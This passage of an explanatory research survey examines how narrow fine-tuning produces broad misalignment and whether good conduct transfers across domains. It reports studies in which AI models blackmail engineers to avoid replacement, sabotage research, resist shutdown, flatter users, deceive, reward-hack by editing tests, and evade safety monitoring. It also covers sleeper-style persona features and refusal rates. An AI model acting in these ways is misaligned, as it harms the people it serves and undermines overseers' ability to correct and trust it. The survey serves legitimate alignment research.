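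The researchers compared each feature's activity before and after the bad fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most on average. A feature could rise along with misconduct without causing it, so they tested for causes by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in web text and to prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by asking it to play a role. Adding it made an ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed their misalignment.

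One explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many sorts of people, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely, including an unpleasant character. That character's other habits then show up in conversations unrelated to the training data.

Work on other models supports much of this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Steering single features raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62% and brought badly trained models nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the texts most closely tied to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

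The idea that training strengthens a single evil character is probably too simple, though. Wang and colleagues themselves found that the misconduct varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports further evidence from a model trained on bad medical advice, which misbehaved in 4.5% of its answers. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had strengthened the same character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

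*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a different reason for caution. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. There is good evidence that certain features cause misconduct in GPT-4o, because steering works in both directions, but much weaker evidence that one persona is behind every case. Developers who watch for that persona alone could be misled.

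### Why the broad lesson is the easier one

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give bad advice in general. Both lessons fit the training examples, which are all about medicine. In practice, the training also changed models' conduct outside medicine, which experts failed to predict in a survey registered before the results came out.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, compared the two solutions directly. The narrow one exists, and a model can learn it, but only if the experimenter adds something to the training. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. The researchers added a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities has moved from another. In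 outline, training then minimizes

loss on the bad examples + λ · (KL divergence from the original model)

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Drifting away from the original model's behavior now has a price, and the narrow solution becomes the better bargain.

Without the penalty, training favors the general solution because it reaches a lower loss. The general solution is also more stable, meaning that small disturbances to the model damage it less, and it has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text. A likely reason is that the narrow solution requires the model to learn both to behave badly and to do so only when the subject is medicine, whereas the general solution can use a distinction between good and bad conduct that the model already learned in pretraining.

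Developers therefore have to work deliberately to keep a change inside one domain. Separate evidence is needed on whether training in good behavior also spreads, because a model that already behaves fairly well has less to gain from a general instruction to behave well.

### A rule for how much spreads

The amount that a trained behavior spreads to other domains is fairly regular. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 3, and Falcon Mamba, which has a different internal design. They trained some copies to give unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, and also tested them on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social advice. They trained other copies to give sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, and also tested those on finance,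 security and sports. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, so that some copies barely picked up the behavior and others showed it nearly all the time.

Each copy therefore had an in-domain rate, the share of its answers that showed the conduct on the topic it had trained on, and an out-of-domain rate for every other topic. A rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line drawn through raw rates soon runs out of room. The researchers first applied the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the point z, and Φ⁻¹ works backwards from the share to the point. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into about 1.28 and 10% into about −1.28. Near the extremes it stretches the scale, so that going from 90% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 85%. After this transformation the points lay close to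 a line:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

The intercept α sets how common the conduct is elsewhere when the in-domain rate is 50%, and the slope β sets how steeply the rate elsewhere rises with the in-domain rate. The table shows three example lines with invented values.

| In-domain rate | α = −0.8, β = 0.8 | α = −0.8, β = 0.4 | α = 0, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 9% | 10% |
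| 50% | 21% | 21% | 50% |
| 90% | 59% | 39% | 90% |

The first entry comes from multiplying Φ⁻¹(0.10) = −1.28 by 0.8 and subtracting 0.8, which gives −1.83. About 3% of the bell curve lies below that point. In the first line, transfer also grows as the in-domain rate rises. When that rate is near 10%, raising it by one percentage point raises the rate elsewhere by about a third of a point, compared with almost 1.8 points when it is near 90%. A fixed amount of transfer, like the s in the developer's illustration, is therefore only an approximation for small changes.

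A simple picture would produce exactly this rule, although it is not part of the paper. Suppose training gives a model one overall tendency t towards the conduct, and each prompt has a threshold that t must exceed before the conduct appears. If the thresholds in each domain follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the rate in that domain is Φ((t − μ)/σ). Eliminating t from the equations for two domains gives a straight line with

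α = (μ_in − μ_out)/σ_out and β = σ_in/σ_out

On this picture the line depends on the prompts alone. More training slides a model along it but can't move it off.

That is close to what the experiments found. When the researchers pooled all five models, R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was at least 0.9 in each of the 14 main pairs of topics. It was 0.97 for unsafe conduct that spread from medicine to home repairs. The slope hardly changed with weight decay, a standard way of restraining training, or with a method that limits how freely the weights can move. Such settings reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less.

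Predicting the behavior of a new model is harder. The team fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth model's behavior from its in-domain rates. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice the line was less accurate than guessing the fifth model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. A developer could use such a line as an early warning, but would still need to test each new model.

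The levels also depend heavily on the judging method. On the same set of answers about medicine and home repairs, the team's own method counted 25% as unsafe, while the stricter criteria of Betley and colleagues counted 4%. The straight-line pattern held under both methods, but the gap shows why rates from different studies are hard to compare, even when each study is internally consistent.

### Flattery spreads almost in full

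A model that learned to flatter people who asked about the law also flattered people who asked about finance or sports, at nearly the same rate. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the new topics as if it had been trained on them.

This matters for uses where feedback is weak. If a developer rewards pleasing answers and users mostly ask for personal advice, the flattery will probably also appear, about as strongly, when someone asks about a drug dose. However, the prompts in these tests were similar. In the published examples, a user states a mistaken belief and the model warmly agrees. The tests do not cover praise for a bad program or for the model's own unfinished work.

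Training a model to flatter can also worsen its other faults. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, training on one set of sycophantic answers worsened the other faults they measured by an average of 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The effect of other bad training data on sycophancy was less uniform. Averaged over all thirteen bad datasets, the rise in sycophancy ranged from almost nothing in one small Gemma model to 0.44 in a Ministral model, which had also lost some of its general ability.

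Mukherjee and colleagues found one way to change the slope. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the larger Qwen model, and the team trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of topics. In the pair from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 when they trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three.

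A shallower slope doesn't guarantee less spreading, as the second column of the table shows at 10%, so the team also compared copies that had learned the conduct equally well. Across all these comparisons, the median advantage of the last layers was only about 2 percentage points. Among copies that gave unsafe answers at least half the time in their own domain, it was 28 points. Where a model stores a lesson evidently matters, which a single overall tendency can't explain. The choice of layers made no difference for sycophancy, the fault that people asking for personal advice are most likely to meet, so this technique offers no protection against it.

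### Distance, format and task

All these lines connect one kind of advice with another, and there are good reasons to expect less transfer between uses that differ more. Before training a model on bad data, Li and colleagues averaged its activations on the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts from real chat users lay from that average. After training, they scored the model's answers to the test prompts. The farther a prompt lay from the average, the less harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

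Distance partly reflects how open-ended a prompt is. In the three advice datasets, prompts near the center tended to be more open-ended, and an open question leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a translation. Li and colleagues found no such link for insecure code, so distance seems to have some effect of its own.

The format of the training examples also makes a large difference. In one dataset, the model claims to have unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues rewrote the exchange as a programming task, with a function that returns the same sentence about recorder solos. They also rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for advice. Changing the format without changing the content reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had earlier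 found that their insecure-code models gave a larger share of misaligned answers when asked to answer ordinary questions as Python code, even models that had seemed fine when they answered in plain prose.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's topic from its task by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They trained a model on bad answers in one of the twelve combinations and tested it on all of them. Misconduct spread easily between topics when the task stayed the same, but usually weakened when the task changed. The exception was that it spread a great deal between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user directly what to do.

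In a related experiment by the same team, a model that had learned from another model that behaved badly in medical tutoring misbehaved on 75% of medical advice prompts and 45% of finance tutoring prompts. On summaries of sports texts, where both the topic and the task were different, it misbehaved 26% of the time. Part of this contrast reflects the prompts themselves, because advice offers more opportunities for harm than a summary does. The team therefore repeated the comparison with an artificial language in which it could set the similarity of topics and tasks independently, and again the task mattered more.

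### From code to companionship

Coding and companionship differ in both subject and the kind of response they call for. A request for a function calls for a program in a strict format, while a message from a lonely person calls for open-ended talk. The evidence about distance, format and task suggests that a lesson learned from code should carry over to companionship in weakened form. Nobody has fitted the probit rule to this pair, so its α and β are unknown.

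The insecure-code experiment shows that training in one domain can change behavior in others, although the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Transfer to personal conversation is more likely because these conversations are open-ended, and a model could give a harmful reply to almost any message from a lonely user.

Personal, medical, legal and financial advice, by contrast, involve much the same task, and a model that learns to flatter users in one of these domains flatters them nearly as much in the others. Most of these domains also provide weak feedback. This limits how much market discipline can help, because the domain where customers complain most effectively is very different from the domains that need correction, and faults can spread easily among the latter.

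Besides writing code, a coding agent explains its choices, reviews people's designs and reports on what it has done. These tasks are closer to the model's other uses than coding is. A report that a program is finished and a report that a set of business records is clean should both be honest accounts of work the customer hasn't checked. If programmers' complaints changed how a model writes such reports, the customer with the overnight errand would be more likely to benefit than the person asking about a partner. That inference extends results from short exchanges to long agent tasks, which these studies did not test.

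### Imitation and reward

Most of these experiments produce bad conduct by fine-tuning a model to imitate thousands of bad answers. A developer who responds to customers instead collects good examples, or rewards answers that pass a test or please a user, and few of its bad examples are deliberate.

Accidental errors in a dataset seem less dangerous than a dataset made up entirely of bad examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, broad misalignment became visible once wrong answers made up a quarter of the health data, or once insecure answers made up three quarters of the code data. The toxic persona feature rose when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model still passed the usual test questions. Incorrect answers written by people also had less effect than those generated by a model. The human-written answers caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model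 had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Wang and colleagues also ran the experiment with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how customers' reactions reach a model. They gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini questions about code, health, law and cars, and a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. The model had no bad answers to copy, but it still became misaligned on unrelated questions in many of the runs. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. A score contains far less information than a page of text, so the researchers conclude that the general pattern must have been easy to find, probably because the model already contained it.

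Askin and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. Their student model wrote its own answers, and a misaligned teacher model only scored each word by how likely the teacher would have been to choose it. The student picked up more misconduct this way than by imitating the teacher's text, even though the prompts were harmless. Word-by-word scores carry much more information than a thumbs-up or a canceled contract, but the result suggests that removing bad text from the training data is not enough if the scorer is misaligned.

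In both experiments, the researchers deliberately chose a bad training target. A developer under pressure from programmers wants to reward code that works, and training produces bad conduct only if the developer's tests also reward something else.

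## Whether training good behavior in one domain improves others

Market discipline can help people in poorly checked domains only if good conduct spreads from one domain to another, as bad conduct does. In May and June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published large experiments testing this.

### OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, describe an experiment in which OpenAI changed one twentieth of a model's RL data. The team chose fifteen traits it wanted the model to have, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model then wrote conversations in twelve domains, such as medicine, law, business and engineering, that made each trait hard to maintain. For example, truthfulness might mean correcting an unsupported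 medical claim, and caution might mean installing a risky firmware update in stages. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, and the trained model's reward depended on how well it met them.

The experiment compared two models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. The baseline trained only on OpenAI's standard mixture of RL tasks, while the other model trained on a version with 5% of that mixture replaced by trait conversations. On new trait conversations, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607, so the training worked in its own domain.

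The team measured transfer with 53 tests built independently of the trait data. The tests covered deception, harmful advice, mental health and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing it as intended). The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

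Some of the gains concern faults that users are likely to encounter in weak-feedback domains. Jagadeesh and colleagues list sycophancy among the improved behaviors in a blog post accompanying the paper. The model's score on a test of unhealthy emotional reliance improved from 0.825 to 1.000. The model also became less deceptive when using tools, although the team had not trained it to behave well with them.

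The trait-trained model solved 30.5% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. Using a twentieth of the training mixture for trait training did not make the model worse at the work that customers check most closely, so k, the crowding-out term in the developer's illustration, may be close to zero within a training run.

The published error bars reflect variation between test samples but not between repeated runs of the same training, so the small gains are less certain than the large ones.

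### From health to code

The multi-domain conversations included engineering and AI research, so some of the tests may have resembled the training data. Two narrower versions of the experiment address this concern. In one, a model trained on trait conversations from every domain except health and science still improved on tests of health and mental health.

The other used only health conversations for training. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and an average improvement of 11.3 points. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its score on a general test of misalignment also rose, from 0.840 to 0.877, but that could have been chance.

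The largest gain the team singled out was on impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The score for avoiding this cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is a big change to get from training on health conversations, although a score of 0.400 still leaves a great deal of cheating.

A second measurement found only a small improvement. To check whether its multi-domain model had become harder to monitor, the team again used impossible coding tasks. The model's rate of misconduct was 47.3%, against 49.7% for the baseline. On the main version of the coding test, the same model had improved about as much as the health-only one, so the gain seems to depend on how the tester sets up and scores the tasks.

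The experiment also runs in the opposite direction from market discipline, since it starts with health, where feedback is weak. OpenAI's grading criteria supplied the judgment that patients often lack. The health-only model's results show that careful training in a poorly checked domain can improve conduct in a well-checked one.

There is also some reason to expect transfer from code to health. In the simple picture behind the probit rule, one overall tendency drives conduct in both domains, so if the line from health to code has slope β, the line from code to health has slope 1/β. Training on code would then improve health advice if it shifted that same tendency. But OpenAI's training on health conversations rewarded honesty and caution directly, whereas passing a software test is mainly evidence that the program works.

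The blog post mentions an example closer to a commercial case. OpenAI adds health data at several stages of training to serve hundreds of millions of users. Jagadeesh and colleagues have noticed that models trained on a lot of this data do especially well on tests of alignment and safety. If the health data is the cause, demand for one service has improved conduct in others. But the observation has no control, and those models may differ in other ways.

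### Refusals and real conversations

A model can avoid many kinds of misconduct by declining to answer. Across a set of alignment tests, the multi-domain model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models on prompts that neither had refused, and the multi-domain model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average.

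That average overstates the improvement beyond the trained traits, because seven of the 20 tests measure those traits themselves. Those seven gained 0.20 on average, while the other thirteen gained only about 0.06. The gains also varied a lot between faults.

| Test | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Gain where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
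| Emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

Refusals can't explain the improvement on coding, since the model refused less often. They may explain most of the improvement on scheming and on deception in written reasoning. A refusal can be the right response to a test that invites misconduct, but it is less useful to the customer with the overnight errand, who needs cleaned records and an honest report. A lonely user might also be dissatisfied with a model that declines four times in ten, even if some of those refusals are wise.

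Models sometimes recognize an artificial test and behave better than usual, so results on real prompts are stronger evidence. Sixteen of the 53 tests used real traffic from OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain was 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 tests works out to about 11.5 points.

These figures give a rough estimate of s, the amount of transfer in the developer's illustration. The score on the trained kind of conversation rose by 0.201. Dividing the average gain on all 53 tests by that gain gives an s of about 0.45, and using only the tests on real traffic gives about 0.18. The tests use different scales, and the training covered many domains at once, so neither number would apply directly to a change made for programmers. Both suggest that transfer is positive but well short of complete.

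### The same conversations with an ordinary reward

OpenAI's most important control for the question of market discipline changed only what the grader rewarded. OpenAI trained another model on the same multi-domain conversations, again as 5% of the mixture, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests of alignment, health and mental health, whereas trait rewards had produced significant gains on seven of them.

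The model improved only when the grader judged whether an answer was honest, fair or careful, so exposure to hard cases in law and medicine was evidently not enough. Much of what customers pay for resembles the ordinary reward, since they want help with a task and expect the model to do as they say. Few check whether the model has stated its uncertainty or treated an absent party fairly. If their satisfaction amounts to a reward for helpfulness, this control suggests that more of that reward will do little to improve conduct in other domains.

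The comparison is imperfect, partly because some customers do complain about dishonesty. A programmer who finds that an agent has reported success on code that doesn't run is objecting to the false report as well as the broken code. If the developer responds by rewarding accurate reports, that training resembles OpenAI's trait training more than the control. One of the fifteen traits was pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, and a company that uses coding agents might well ask for that.

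Customers can also see things that a grader can't. The grader scored answers to written conversations, whereas a business can compare an agent's report with its own records a month later. Customers lose this advantage when nobody makes the comparison, which is usually the case with advice about a relationship.

OpenAI's standard mixture very likely already contained rewards for helpfulness, so the further 5% in the control may have added little. The result doesn't rule out that such rewards improve the conduct of a model that has never received any.

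### When users' approval is the reward

A less welcome difference between real satisfaction and the control is that people also reward answers for being pleasant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta with the heart that users can attach to its chatbot's answers. Hearts have some commercial relevance, since people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week.

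The team trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live trial, the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with 0, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and the drop in helpfulness grew with the weight on hearts. The most visible change was a more bubbly tone. When the team optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!"

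The predictor also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users seldom give a heart to a model that refuses their request. OpenAI's trait training made refusals more common, so a developer guided by user approval would have a reason to undo part of that change.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, reports that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in RL. Users often rate the final answer but not a clarifying question, so the reward favors long answers over useful questions. They also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Meta now uses these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. A developer can therefore reduce the influence of customers' reactions before they affect the model's weights.

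Purchases have similar problems to hearts as a training signal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated customers chose between two sales pitches, and the researchers trained models on the winners. After training on the customers' choices and comments, one Llama model won about 56% of its contests against its earlier version, and its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Across all the tasks and training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were the same model's social media posts, which became more accurate. The experiment measured conduct only within the domain of training, so it doesn't show whether a model that becomes less honest in sales also becomes less honest in other work, such as bookkeeping.

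The earlier formula for a small training step can combine these results. Suppose customers' reactions amount to a reward R = h·H + t·T + f·F, where H is plain helpfulness, T is honest and careful conduct, and F is flattery. The weights h, t and f describe how much each one matters to them. Conduct C in another domain then changes by about

ΔC ≈ η (h ∇C·∇H + t ∇C·∇T + f ∇C·∇F)

OpenAI's control suggests the first product is close to zero, and its trait training suggests the second is positive. Experiments in which flattery spread between topics suggest the third is negative. If so, the content of customer pressure matters more than the amount. Programmers who object to false reports raise t, and people who enjoy agreement raise f. Nobody has measured these weights for any commercial model.

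### Teaching Claude Why

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested models in invented stories where an agent could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude why*, the company's short account for general readers, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's later work to fix this shows what kind of training spreads to other domains, but it owed little to market discipline, because the company found the fault itself and no customer had complained of blackmail.

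In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when tempted to do so. The rate averaged 22% across the three behaviors. They then wrote thousands of similar stories and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which it resisted the temptation. Although the examples closely resembled the test, the rate fell only to 15%.

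Next, they used a hidden instruction to encourage the model to think about ethics as it wrote new answers to such stories, and removed the instruction before training. The model did the right thing in both sets of examples, but in the new set it also explained why. Training on this set reduced misconduct to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens of such examples (a token is a word or part of a word), the rate fell to about 1%.

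The researchers got the same result with only 3 million tokens of very different training data. In these conversations, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The model has no tools and faces no temptation itself. A model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader automated audit of its conduct than one trained on near-copies of the test.

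Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. Claude checked each draft answer against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without that step, the answers lacked good reasons, and training on the conversations about ethics left misconduct at 19%, hardly better than before.

Customers seldom supply such reasons. A complaint describes what the model did wrong, and a failing software test explains even less. A developer that only turns complaints into examples of correct behavior is using the method that reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. It can add the reasons itself, but customers can't tell whether it has if the fault they noticed goes away.

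Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with broader methods. A customer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

### Why safe chat did not produce safe agents

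Kutasov and colleagues asked why Claude 4 models had behaved badly as agents. Rewards elsewhere in training might have encouraged the misconduct, or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They concluded that the second was largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had been chat without tool calls. That was enough when people used the models mainly for chat, but it left agents without clear guidance.

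Several results support this diagnosis. Further RL made the models behave better on these tests, which would be odd if RL had caused the problem. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in a story wasn't named Claude, as if it no longer applied what it had learned about its own role. In another experiment, the team added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were useless for the requests, but the model still improved somewhat faster on the tests of temptation.

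This is an example of weak transfer in a model that many people were paying to use. Anthropic had trained good conduct into one product, and much of it did not carry over to another that ran on the same weights. This result fits the finding by Askin and colleagues that a behavior weakens when the task changes. But the advice conversations, which were also chat without tools, did improve the agents, so good conduct can transfer despite a change of format. The answers in those conversations explained principles that apply in either setting, while the older safety training was mostly responses to harmful requests.

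Market discipline can come too late, because developers build safety training around the products they already have, and new uses can outgrow that training before customers learn which faults to look for. In this case, an audit during training exposed the gap. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other failures in newer agents, including Claude models.

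Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating. This exception matters because programmers' demands enter training mainly through software tests.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Both companies studied their own models, relied partly on their own tests and had an interest in showing that their safety training works. Their researchers designed the rewards and wrote or commissioned the examples. The results therefore show what a developer can achieve when it tries to improve conduct broadly, which is a more favorable situation than when it reacts to complaints. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments at full scale, but some have tested the main ideas on smaller models.

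In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary help and half safe responses to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often on a general safety test. The copies also improved on categories that the team had removed from their training data, though broader training worked better. This is independent evidence that good conduct can spread. However, every safety test measured whether the model would go along with a harmful request, so the improvement was across topics within much the same task.

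de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of reasons with a harmless habit. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers that ended with the result in a box, then asked it questions about other subjects. With examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate was 94.5%.

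This result is weaker support for Anthropic than it looks, because a neutral sentence saying the question was one of a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, and the researchers can't explain why any of them worked. Some of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore have little to do with what the reasons mean. Anthropic's own comparison doesn't rule this out, because its better examples differed from the plain ones in more than one sentence.

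De la Fuente and Conmy also trained models to resist being shut down. The model trained on examples with the fullest first-person reasons for staying in operation resisted most in new situations. Explanations can evidently help both good and bad traits generalize.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. OpenAI got a negative result with a related method. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compared three copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini. One was trained on about 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on documents about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained on reasoning, mathematics and code.

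The three models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The differences largely disappeared on more realistic chat tests, where both kinds of document tended to help a little, and agent tests also showed no clear difference between the models. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did best. These results show that good examples can improve conduct near the training data without changing much elsewhere, though the experiment did not exactly repeat Anthropic's work, since the documents differed and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training.

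### Whether the improvement lasts

Developers keep training their models as customers make new demands, so an improvement also has to last through later training. De la Fuente and Conmy took a larger Qwen model that other researchers had trained to behave better as an agent, and continued training it on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of its improvement. Another version, which had first been trained on documents about the intended values, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

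The companies report more durable results. In Anthropic's experiments, models that behaved better at the start of RL continued to behave better than the others, although that RL was itself aimed at preventing harm. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their trait-trained model on bad medical advice, and its conduct outside medicine worsened much less than a comparison model's. The comparison model had received no RL at all, so ordinary RL may account for some of the difference.

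They also instructed both the trait-trained model and the baseline to act as a poor medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. This comparison is fairer because both models had trained with the same amount of computing. However, it tests pressure from a prompt, whereas a developer that responds to programmers' complaints changes the model's weights again. None of these experiments measured how honest a model's advice remains after a long period of RL on code.

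## What coding teaches when a model can pass the tests by cheating

Programmers notice many faults in a model's code quickly, but not quickly enough to score every attempt during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore mostly use automatic tests, which a program can pass without doing what the programmer wanted. If training on code teaches a model this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, then coding, the domain with the strongest feedback, could make the model behave worse elsewhere.

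### What a test rewards

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to a number puzzle. The model gets a few numbers and must combine them to reach a target. For example, it can reach 23 from 2, 3 and 7 with 7 × 3 + 2. One file holds the puzzle and the model's answer, and another holds the test, but the model can edit both. It can change the target to an easier one or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. Either way, the training software gives it a reward of 1, the same as for a correct answer. The researchers also check each answer against the original puzzle, but they keep that result out of training. An attempt counts as cheating if it earns the reward without solving the original puzzle.

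Cheating raises a model's reward most on the problems it finds hardest to solve honestly. A cheat that always passes raises the average reward from 0.9 to 1 on problems the model solves in 90% of its attempts, but from 0.1 to 1 on problems it solves in 10%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote the example solutions for this experiment, occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

Customers judge code after it has passed the tests, and by other standards, because they have to run it on their own data and maintain it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes it studied, all of which had passed the tests of a common benchmark. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, so the share may be lower today. A rejection also doesn't imply that the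 agent cheated, since clumsy code can pass a test legitimately.

Tests can also fail correct solutions that work differently from what the test writers expected. OpenAI notes that tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict in this way, because their writers wanted to confirm one particular change. Training on such tests would penalize honest work and make cheating relatively more rewarding.

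### Experiments that disagree

Several teams have trained models in coding environments with known flaws to see what else changes in the models' behavior. An environment is a practice task with its files, tools and scoring.

Anthropic reported the most serious result in August 2026. Its researchers trained an Opus-sized model with large-scale RL on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the trained model attacked computer systems without permission, tampered with its own scoring and tried to evade safety monitoring, all to get a higher score. It also gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack.

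However, the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misconduct. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and they warn that ordinary behavioral tests would hardly have revealed a problem. They think the experiment plausibly shows what a training run would look like without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating, so it probably overstates how much cheating a normal run would reward.

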